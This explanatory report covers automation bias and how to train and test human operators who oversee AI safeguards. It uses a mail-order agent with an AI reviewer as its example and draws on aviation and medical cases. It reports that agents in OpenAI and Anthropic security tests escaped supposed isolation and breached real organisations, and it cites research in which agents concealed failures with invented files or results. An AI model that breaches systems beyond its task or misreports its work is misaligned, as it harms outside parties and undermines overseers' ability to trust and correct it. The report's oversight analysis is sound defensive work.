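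A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task that had failed the automatic check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the researchers call it suggestive. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, students who had seen an aid fail checked it more thoroughly for the rest of the session. One possible reason is that a failed check identifies the fault for participants, so they practice fixing faults but not looking for them.

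Participants' success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They recognised more of the faults, although they did not check more often. Feedback, practice or greater suspicion of the study could explain the improvement. The 39% average does not apply to AI-written code in general, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

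Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use research like this to argue that supervising AI agents erodes the attention and skill needed to supervise them. Their position paper has no new experiment, and much of its argument relies on Bainbridge's irony and on studies of other automation. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train some AI systems on people's approvals, so if tired users approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training could make such summaries more common and careful review even less likely. They present this loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

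They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out, especially since participants in the programming study improved within a single session. In response to the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, they argue that users rarely study explanations in detail and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

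### Tests that specialists wrongly thought were isolated

AI developers rely on safeguards too. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that tests they had believed were isolated had reached real systems.

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, assuming that they could not affect anything outside the test. But the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

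Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The company had assumed the tests were contained, but it had misconfigured them, and the problem dated back to April.

Staff at both companies understood AI agents far better than most operators do, so general ignorance of the technology is an unlikely explanation. The tests themselves may have made the failures harder to spot, because people testing hacking ability expect to see attacks in the records and can mistake an attack on a real system for the test going to plan. These cases don't show how often isolation fails, because nobody has published a count of the tests in which it held.

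### What developers tell models about other safeguards

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, states that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, since Anthropic and the businesses that deploy it often have their own. A model trained to act as if it were the only safeguard might refuse many harmless requests. But if this guidance makes a model more willing to answer borderline requests, preventing misuse depends partly on filters that a particular business may not have installed. A business deploying the model should therefore check which safeguards are in place.

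Anthropic instructs Claude Code to respect the boundary when automated review blocks an action, and to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to decide. When a filter finds suspicious instructions in a web page or file, it warns the agent to treat that content with caution and keep to what the user asked for.

In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be open about how confident it is and honest about what it has and hasn't done. This is not evidence that Claude behaves that way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or giving unsupported results. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues thought that an agent was wrong about its own reasons about 10% of the time, and just as confident when it was wrong. This is one person's impression, but if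 it is right, an operator could not detect these errors from the agent's tone. If an agent reports that all the tests passed, the operator should check the test log.

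## What training for AI systems with built-in safeguards should cover

General AI training usually explains how language models work, why they make mistakes and how to word a request. In experiments, doctors and students who had received such training still accepted many wrong answers. Operators of an AI system with built-in safeguards probably also need practice with its particular safeguards, including recognizing what each one misses and responding when that happens.

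### Whether AI training protects people

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult advice from ChatGPT alongside their usual sources. Half the physicians got the advice unchanged, and the other half got advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the six cases.

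Physicians who received unchanged advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received wrong advice also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The second group received wrong advice in only half of its cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

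Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped; untrained physicians might have done even worse. The comparison also combines two effects, because physicians who got wrong advice were sometimes misled and also lacked the correct advice the others had. Even a physician who ignored ChatGPT completely might have scored below the group with correct advice. Still, the quality of the advice clearly mattered even after 20 hours of training.

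Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a much shorter form of training. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely. The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%. The longer text seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad, although they felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely.

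That text took about four minutes to read, and longer training with practice looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a request would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the request. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of the suggestions left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete requests, compared with 66.7% for the others. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

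Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict what they did, which is another reason to judge training by behaviour.

Another trial, reported in Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene's *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), tested training against sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Sixty adults ranked items for imagined survival situations, discussed the ranking with a chatbot and submitted a final version. Everyone watched a video about sycophancy. Then 28 people learned general rules for wording requests, while 32 learned to leave out their own assumptions and ask for criticism and evidence. After the second kind of training,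 the chatbot was less likely to repeat a person's wrong choice at exactly the same rank. But the share of wrong choices it repeated did not fall significantly, and people's final rankings did not significantly improve. These results are preliminary.

Changing what people see when they make a decision may help more than general training does. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI, who got wrong LLM advice on three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic light for each piece of advice, based on ratings by three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light is also a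 safeguard that can miss errors, and physicians who used it for long enough could come to depend on it.

None of these trials tested training on the safeguards of a particular AI system, so the curriculum below is based partly on the older experiments with diagnostic aids and simulators. Unlike the courses in these trials, it has operators practise on the system they will supervise, with both sound and harmful actions.

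### A team whose agent changes customer records

Suppose a mail-order company has an AI agent that reads customers' emails and updates their records. It can change an address, merge duplicate records or enter a new bank account for refunds. A second AI model, the reviewer, compares each change with the email and allows or blocks it. One of twelve staff members must then accept any allowed merge or new bank account, while other allowed changes take effect at once. The agent's database account has no permission to delete records, and the company backs up the database every night.

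The staff need to learn seven things, in this order:

| What to teach | Exercise | Sign of mastery |
|---|---|---|
| What each safeguard covers | Predict which safeguard, if any, will stop each of 12 proposed changes, then run them on a copy of the database | Picks out the changes that nothing will stop, including a kind the trainer has not discussed |
| How often the reviewer misses, and how the company measured this | Use the test results to work out how many misses to expect next month | Gets the number right and names a condition that would make it wrong |
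| How to tell that a safeguard is off, changed or out of scope | Process changes while the trainer switches the reviewer off without notice | Notices before accepting another change and says what protection remains |
| Which checks remain the operator's | Judge a mix of sound and harmful changes before seeing the reviewer's decisions | Stops the harmful ones, accepts the sound ones and gives the evidence for each |
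| How to stop the agent and contain the harm | Stop it during a staged fault and find every record it has wrongly changed | Finishes without help before the next refunds go out |
| How to report a miss | Write a report on a staged miss | A colleague can reproduce the miss from the report alone |
| What to relearn after an update | Repeat the first exercise with changes that the old and new versions treat differently | Predicts what the new version will do |

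### What the safeguards cover and how often they miss

Staff who know a system has several safeguards may assume that each covers the gaps in the others. Suppose a fraudster emails the company in a customer's name and asks for refunds to go to a new bank account. The change matches the email, so the reviewer has no reason to block it. The agent has permission to change bank accounts, and the backup can restore the old account number but not the money. Only the staff member asked to accept the change can stop the fraud. Working through a case like this shows trainees why they have to check a change even when the reviewer seems to have checked it already.

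Staff also need to know roughly how many harmful changes get through. The expected number of misses is the number of harmful attempts multiplied by the share that the safeguard misses. If a safeguard catches 99% of harmful attempts and there are 10,000 a month, it misses 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The figures that Anthropic has published for the automated review in its coding agent would give more:

| Catch rate | What it describes | Misses per 100 harmful attempts | Misses per 10,000 |
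|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | An assumed figure | 1 | 100 |
| 94.3% | Invented attempts to send data to outsiders | About 6 | 570 |
| 89% | Dangerous commands planted in a coding task | 11 | 1,100 |
| 83% | Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17 | 1,700 |

The mail-order company has to run its own test rather than use Anthropic's rates, because its reviewer does a different job. Suppose it tries 300 harmful changes on a copy of the database: 100 wrong addresses, 100 wrong bank accounts and 100 merges of two different people's records. The reviewer blocks 297 and misses three, all merges. The overall miss rate in the test is 1%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 3%.

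Suppose the agent proposes 40,000 changes a month and one in 400 is harmful, or 100 a month. If the mix of harmful changes is the same as in the test, the reviewer will miss an average of one a month. If they are all wrong merges, it will miss about three. Neither figure includes the fraudulent emails, because the test contained none.

Staff will see many more blocks than misses. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable changes, the rate Anthropic measured for ordinary actions, it will add about 160 wrong blocks to the 99 correct ones. About three in five blocks will be mistakes, and staff could easily get into the habit of overriding blocks. Trainees should hear this figure before they start, and learn why each block still needs checking.

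Checking a random sample of allowed changes is a poor way to confirm the miss rate. If staff check 1,000 and find nothing wrong, up to 3 in 1,000 allowed changes could still be harmful, or about 120 a month, so staff can't tell whether there is one miss a month or 100. Deliberate tests give a much better estimate, though only for the kinds of harm they include.

### How to recognise that a safeguard is off, changed or out of scope

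Before teaching staff to recognise a reviewer that has stopped working, the trainer has to find out from the supplier or by testing whether the agent waits or carries on when the reviewer doesn't respond. In this company it carries on, and the only sign of the failure is a blank in the log's "reviewed" column.

A lack of blocks can also be a warning. With about 259 blocks a month, staff can expect nearly 12 on a working day. If blocks occur independently and the agent is as busy as usual, the chance of a half-day without any is only about 0.3%. Staff who see no blocks all morning should suspect that the reviewer is off or that somebody has changed it. Operators can't use this check on a safeguard that almost never acts, because a morning without blocks would be normal.

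An altered reviewer is harder to recognise because it still allows some changes and blocks others. Staff should know where the screen shows the reviewer's version number and which version the company tested.

An action is out of scope if the safeguard was never meant to judge it or never receives it. Fraudulent emails are one example. Another is a bulk import, which changes many database records at once without going through the reviewer or the queue. It would be better for the company to block the agent from using the bulk-import tool. Until it does, staff need to recognise a bulk import in the log.

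### Which checks remain the operator's

The company should name the evidence staff need to check for each risky change, because an instruction like "Review the agent's work carefully" doesn't specify what to compare. Most participants in the programming study described earlier did extra checks, but many of these checks could not have revealed the fault. For a merge, for example, staff would compare dates of birth and past orders. For a new bank account, they would phone the customer on the number that was on file before the email arrived.

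Asking the agent to confirm a merge is not an independent check, because the agent may agree with a leading question such as "these two are the same person, aren't they?" A neutral question may help a little, but the training by Koyuturk and colleagues did not stop the chatbot from repeating people's mistakes. Requiring an explanation also has limits. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which explanations did not fully protect clinicians from a biased model.

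That article recommends practice with deliberately wrong advice. Like Vaishya and Vaish, it also recommends that doctors make their own assessment before they see the AI's. This order also suits training for the customer-records team, because staff who have already seen "allowed" may look only for reasons to agree. Most changes in the practice set should be sound, including some that look odd. Otherwise, trainees may start rejecting too much, as the Estonian pupils did.

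The trainer should review each decision against the evidence with trainees, because they may not know whether the AI has helped or misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students attended a lecture on the limits of AI, then diagnosed a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them.

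### How to stop the agent, contain the harm and report the miss

An agent can do a lot of damage while someone decides whether to stop it. At 40,000 changes a month, this one makes about 230 an hour during working hours, so a 15-minute delay lets it make nearly 60 more. Staff should be able to stop it on suspicion without asking a manager, and the company should accept that some stops will be unnecessary.

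Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done, and changes already in the queue may still go through. In this company, staff stop the agent, hold outgoing refunds and ask the engineer on duty to suspend the agent's access to the database. They then list every change since the last one they know was correct. Trainees need to practise restoring only the affected records. Restoring the whole database from the nightly backup would usually be a mistake, because it would also erase up to 1,800 changes made that day, nearly all of them correct.

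Training should teach staff to report a miss as well as correct the record, because the reviewer may be missing the same kind of change for the other eleven people on the team, each of whom sees too few misses to notice a pattern. A useful report gives the customer's email, the change, the reviewer's decision and version, how the staff member found the problem, and whether they looked for similar cases. Someone then has to tell the whole team about any new weakness, which nobody did for the Patriot crews.

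### The briefing

The company can put most of this on one page:

> The agent changes customer records by itself. A second AI model, the reviewer, compares each change with the customer's email and blocks changes that do not match. In our September test of version 4, it blocked 297 of 300 harmful changes. The three it missed were all merges of two different people's records. Expect it to miss about 3 wrong merges in 100, though the true figure could be as high as 8 or 9. About three in five of its blocks are mistakes, so read the email before you override one. The reviewer cannot verify that an email came from the customer, and it does not check bulk imports. Before you accept a merge, compare the dates of birth and past orders. Before you accept a new bank account, phone the customer on the number we already had. You do not have to check other changes unless something looks wrong. Press Stop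 if the "reviewed" column is blank, the version number is not 4, you see a bulk import, or there have been no blocks all morning. You do not need permission. Then hold the refunds and call the engineer on duty. Report every harmful change that the reviewer allowed, even if you have already corrected it.

### Two failure exercises

Both exercises use a copy of the database with fictitious customers. In the first, the reviewer is working but misses an error. The trainee processes 30 changes, most of them sound. In one, the agent proposes merging the records of two customers named Maria Lopez who live at the same address, and the reviewer allows it. Their dates of birth are 31 years apart because they are mother and daughter. Another merge looks more suspicious but is correct. The surnames differ because the customer has married, but the date of birth, phone number and past orders all match.

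The trainee should reject the first merge, accept the second, look for similar merges and write a report. If they accept the first, the trainer asks which details they compared, then shows them the two dates. Later they get another wrong merge with different evidence, such as two brothers who share a phone number, so that they don't learn to look only for mothers and daughters.

In the second exercise, the trainer switches off the reviewer while the trainee is busy answering customers' questions. The "reviewed" column goes blank, and for ten minutes the agent makes only correct changes. Then it uses bulk import to give 40 customers the same bank account for refunds. A trainee who notices the blank column stops the agent before it does any harm, while one who notices only the repeated account number can still hold the refunds. The trainer records how many changes went through after the first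 warning sign, whether the trainee found all 40 records, and whether any money would have left the company.

The Berlin experiments found that practice with one kind of failure did little to help with another, so a trainee who does well in one exercise may still fail the other. All trainees should therefore do both, in varying order.

### When to repeat the training

The company needs a written rule for refreshers, because an update can change the reviewer without changing anything on the screen except a version number. Its rule could be:

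The 300-change test should be repeated, with at least 50 new changes, whenever anyone alters the model, instructions or permissions of the agent or the reviewer. Before staff supervise the new version, they should be shown every kind of change that the old version blocked and the new one allows. The whole team should repeat the exercises if the agent takes on a new kind of task or the reviewer misses a kind of harm that is not in the briefing. Anyone who overlooks a real or planted failure should also repeat them, and everyone should repeat them after six months.

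The test changes are new because a developer may have used the old ones to improve the reviewer. The six-month limit is only a starting point, and the company should adjust it after testing people at the start of their refreshers. Staff do not need to repeat the whole course after every update. If the new version misses wrong addresses that the old one blocked, ten minutes on a few examples may be enough, as long as staff then have to handle one themselves.

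### What the law requires

Two duties in the European Union's AI Act bear on this training. The first, in Article 14, concerns human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and credit assessment. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, remain alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and override or disregard them. The duty to make this oversight possible falls mainly on the company that designs the system. Alertness to automation bias is a weak standard by itself, because the physicians in Pakistan had been trained in critical evaluation and still did worse with wrong advice.

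Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

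The second duty, AI literacy under Article 4, also covers ordinary systems. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), which suggests role-specific training, internal guidance and regular awareness activities. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that organisations do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes this as closer to an obligation of means than of result. The European Commission originally proposed removing the duty from organisations.

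If the mail-order company operates in the EU, Article 4 therefore applies to it now. Article 14 probably never will, as long as the agent only updates records and doesn't, for example, assess customers' credit. A general video about AI might well count as a measure under Article 4, but the trials give little reason to think it would help staff catch a wrong merge, so the company should treat the law as a minimum.

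Aviation guidance is more specific about what operators should do. Vaishya and Vaish cite safety alerts and advisory circulars in which the US Federal Aviation Administration stresses that pilots must keep up their manual flying skills, follow what the automation is doing and continuously check whether its outputs are reasonable. These documents don't bind airlines as a regulation would, but an examiner can more easily observe whether a pilot compares an automated value with another source than whether the pilot is "aware" of a bias. Checking birth dates before merging customer records applies the same idea.

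### Whether training shifts the blame to operators

A serious objection is that training lets an organisation blame its staff for failures they had no real chance to prevent. After an accident, managers can show a signed attendance sheet and say the operator knew the system could be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that responsibility for overseeing AI already falls almost entirely on users. Companies tell them to "audit" or "double-check" the output but give them almost no means of doing so. The law or a profession may also hold the individual responsible. Vaishya and Vaish, for example, write that a surgeon remains responsible for the decision when an AI system recommends an inappropriate operation.

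The workload in the example shows how unfair this could become. If the twelve staff had to check all 40,000 changes at two minutes each, they would each spend about five hours a day checking. They would soon start skipping checks, which more training could not fix, and whoever happened to accept the harmful change would get the blame.

The curriculum requires much less checking. Suppose that 3,000 of the changes are merges, which take two minutes each to check, and 1,000 are new bank accounts, which take five minutes each because of the phone call. Checking them all would take each person about 42 minutes a day. If the company can't schedule that time, it has learned before an accident that its plan for oversight doesn't work. The exercises can also reveal that trainees lack the authority to act. If a trainee recognises the fault but has no working stop button, or has to wait for a manager,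 the company has failed the exercise, not the trainee.

The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Training alone would not satisfy that duty. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to rotate staff and teach them to recognise fatigue, and they want developers to build in pauses that help people think.

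A company can still run the exercises, ignore what they reveal and keep the attendance sheet as proof of training. One protection is to have the responsible manager sign the briefing too, confirming that staff have time for each check and may stop the agent without permission. If the manager can't sign, the company should either limit what the agent may do or accept in writing that nobody is checking those changes.

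## How to test whether the training worked, and when to change the design instead

To find out whether the training worked, an organisation has to observe what operators do when a safeguard fails without warning. A completed course and a signed briefing show only that operators received the training.

Course scores mostly reflect what people can do when they know a test is coming, as the Patriot crews' drills and the 747 pilots' trouble with unfamiliar emergencies showed. Written questions also reveal that something has failed, and noticing the failure is the hardest part.

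Stated trust can change without a change in behaviour, as it did in the spacecraft experiment. If operators report less trust after a course, they may be checking more, ignoring a good safeguard, or just saying what they have learned the trainer wants to hear.

### Running an unannounced test

Suppose the hospital with the invented drug pump wants to test its nurses. Each nurse spends two hours giving 40 doses to mannequins on a simulated ward. The nurses know that the hospital sometimes stages failures, but they think this session is about a new record system. The pump works correctly for the first hour and a half and blocks two real overdoses. This long normal run matters because people catch failures more often early in a session.

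Then, while a colleague is asking the nurse a question, the pump accepts an overdose. Someone has entered a child's weight as 44 kg when it is 44 pounds, or 20 kg, so the dose is more than twice what it should be. The observer records four results:

- **Detection:** whether the nurse notices the wrong weight or dose before the drug can do harm.
- **Time to act:** how long the nurse takes to stop the pump after the wrong weight appears.
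- **Correct action:** whether the nurse follows the emergency instructions or, for example, restarts the pump.
- **Needless intervention:** how many sound doses the nurse stops, and how many correct blocks the nurse overrides.

The hospital should set the time limit before the test, based on how quickly the drug does harm. If harm occurs after three minutes, a nurse who stops the pump after four fails the test, even though the nurse detected the failure. An average time of two minutes would not show that one nurse in five took longer than three.

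The people tested should be ordinary operators. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) calls including representative users a core best practice. A hospital that tested only its trainers or keenest volunteers would probably overestimate how well the rest of the staff would do.

Nurses who do well on a test after training might have done equally well before it. To check whether the training helped, the hospital could train a randomly chosen half of them, test everyone, and then train the rest. If 24 of 30 trained nurses catch the overdose, compared with 15 of 30 untrained ones, the difference is 30 percentage points. The training probably helped, but its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 53 points.

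### Scoring both overreliance and underreliance

A nurse who stopped every dose would catch every failure and get a perfect score for detection. The test therefore has to include cases in which the pump is right:

| | The nurse goes along with the pump | The nurse overrides or questions the pump |
|---|---|---|
| The pump is right | Correct | Underreliance |
| The pump is wrong | Overreliance | Correct |

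Underreliance can kill people too. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the ship's AEGIS air-defence system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Navy training favoured human judgement over the system's output. The crew was also fighting Iranian ships at the time, so stress may explain the mistake better than the training.

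Combining missed overdoses and wrongly stopped doses into one percentage can hide a bad tradeoff between them. Suppose that one in 20,000 doses the pump accepts is an overdose. One group of nurses catches 90% of these overdoses but also stops 5% of sound doses. Another catches 70% and stops 0.1%. Over 20,000 doses, the first group catches 0.2 more overdoses on average and stops about 980 more sound doses. That is 4,900 delayed doses for each extra overdose caught, and some delays can harm patients.

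### How many tests are enough

Because a session can hold only one real surprise, it gives only one independent result on detection. Twenty results therefore require about twenty nurses. If all twenty catch the overdose, the 95% upper bound *p* on their miss rate comes from the formula used earlier for safeguards:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

The shortcut 3/*n* is less accurate for small samples. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives it only for *n* above 30.

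| Tests in which every operator caught the failure | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss in 20 tests raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 22%, and bringing it down to 5% would take 93 tests in total with no further misses. The organisation should decide on the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes operators seem better than they are. Several operators will probably miss the failure. If 14 of 20 catch it, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

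These bounds apply only to the kind of failure tested, and only if the results are independent. If the first nurse tells the others about the child's weight, they will expect the error, as they would in an announced drill. With two tests each a year, the twelve staff at the mail-order company described earlier would need about two and a half years to complete 59 tests, and an update would probably have changed the AI reviewer by then. They could pool results with other teams that use the same system or accept a looser bound.

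### Combining the safeguard's miss rate with the operators'

The catch rate matters because it determines how many of the safeguard's misses do harm. If the safeguard misses a share *m* of dangerous cases and operators catch a share *k* of those misses, the share that gets past both is *m* × (1 − *k*). Suppose the safeguard misses 10 of every 100,000 dangerous cases. Training that raised the operators' catch rate from 30% to 70% would cut the number that get past both from 7 to 3.

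The calculation goes wrong if *k* is measured on cases that are easier than the ones the safeguard misses. Suppose that one dangerous case in ten is hard to recognise, and that operators catch 75% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones. Their overall catch rate is 70%. But if the safeguard misses only hard cases, operators catch just 25% of its misses, and 7.5 cases in 100,000 get past both instead of 3. The coding test described earlier suggests that this can happen, since testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated review had missed. Tests should therefore use cases that the safeguard has missed.

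The number of dangerous cases can also change. A ward with 100,000 dangerous cases a year and a 30% catch rate would have 7 uncaught failures. If training raised the catch rate to 70%, and managers felt safe enough to take on 250,000 dangerous cases, the ward would have 7.5. The rate of uncaught failures per case would be lower, but slightly more patients would be at risk from an uncaught overdose. An organisation should track the number of dangerous cases as well as the catch rate.

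Cautious planners might put the upper bound for each rate into the formula. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this compounds the pessimism, so the result is no longer a 95% bound. The result is a reasonable worst case but a poor basis for comparing two designs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX depended on pilots responding in ways that Boeing had not tested under realistic conditions. The plane's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to lower the nose. A high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger MCAS while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.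 If the pilots reversed the movement with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of fault preceded the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157. In both cases, the safeguard reacted to false data by moving the aircraft rather than only warning the pilots.

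*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compares what Boeing had assumed with preliminary findings from the accidents:

| What Boeing assumed about pilots | What happened |
|---|---|
| They would readily recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement | The false reading also shook the control column to warn of a stall and produced alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings |
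| They would immediately trim the aircraft to remove the extra force on the controls | The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 movements but did not fully counter the last few, and the Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first |
| They would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off electric trim | Neither accident crew did so at the first movement |
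| They would not need exceptional skill or strength | After apparently switching off the trim, the Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level |

Boeing had put pilots in a simulator to assess the hazard, but it moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore had to diagnose only a turning trim wheel and a dropping nose. The accident crews also had a shaking column and conflicting readings, and their symptoms pointed to different checklists. Boeing rated the hazard "major," a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic," and that rating determined how much protection the design needed. Its assumptions were the same for all its models and consistent with FAA guidance.

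Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS fault as a familiar runaway stabilizer and left out specific training on it, according to Flying magazine. Kahn and colleagues conclude that Boeing communicated the change to pilots poorly. Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading to the flight manual. The FAA also told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight.

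The Ethiopian crew discussed these switches, and flight data suggest they used them, so the new instructions may have helped. But the stabilizer was still holding the nose down. The data show two brief electric trim movements about half a minute before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, the nose went down again automatically.

A different Lion Air crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They worked through three checklists and switched off the trim only after it had moved by itself several times. The captain then turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. Of the three crews who faced the fault, only one landed safely. If 99 crews in 100 could have recovered, the chance of losing at least two aircraft out of three would have been about 3 in 10,000. Three flights are too few to estimate the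 recovery rate, but they are strong evidence against a rate as high as 99%.

### What the NTSB recommended and what has changed

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reassess any design that relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly, considering every alert that might accompany the fault. If pilots might respond differently, manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training. The NTSB also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked for standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then for a requirement to install them. The FAA and industry had already found the existing methods for testing assumptions about pilots unsatisfactory in a joint study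 in 2002.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the U.S. Code section *Pilot training requirements*, the FAA must independently review the training a manufacturer proposes for a new airliner. Until the FAA has set the requirements, the manufacturer may not offer buyers rebates tied to how much training pilots will need. The manufacturer must also justify its assumptions about pilots' response times with test data, analysis or another technical method, but this duty begins only after the FAA issues separate regulations.

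The MAX's design is also changing. Boeing had developed an MCAS software update with additional protection by the time of the NTSB report. FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* describes two further changes. A synthetic angle-of-attack system is meant to deal with false angle readings, and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings lets pilots silence a false warning that distracts them.

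The FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this set deadlines of October 2027 for newly certificated aircraft and October 2029 for those already in service. Some aircraft may therefore fly without these two changes until eleven years after the Lion Air accident.

The FAA says in *Certification Reform Efforts* that it now examines manufacturers' assumptions about people more extensively, including assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. The process it describes is better, but only realistic tests can show whether a particular assumption is correct. A committee whose recommendations appear in FAA (2022) also wanted manufacturers to tell airlines their assumptions and use airlines' feedback to check them. Hospitals could ask drug pump makers what they have assumed about the people who use the pumps.

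### When to change the design

If operators can't respond before a failure does harm, the organisation should change the design. To find out, it should compare the time available with the slowest responses in unannounced tests. More practice might speed up the slowest operators, but the organisation shouldn't count on that until another test confirms it. Operators may also fail to respond to a danger they can see. In the study by Victor and colleagues, drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle.

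A failure with no visible sign also needs a design change, because trainees would have nothing to learn to recognise. To check whether a failure can be detected, the organisation can tell a few experienced operators that the safeguard may have failed and ask them to find out using only their normal equipment. If they can't, an unsuspecting colleague has almost no chance. Regulators call such hidden faults latent failures. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Overhaul Of Airliner Certification* describes proposed standards for finding and addressing latent failures that could combine with another fault to cause a catastrophe.

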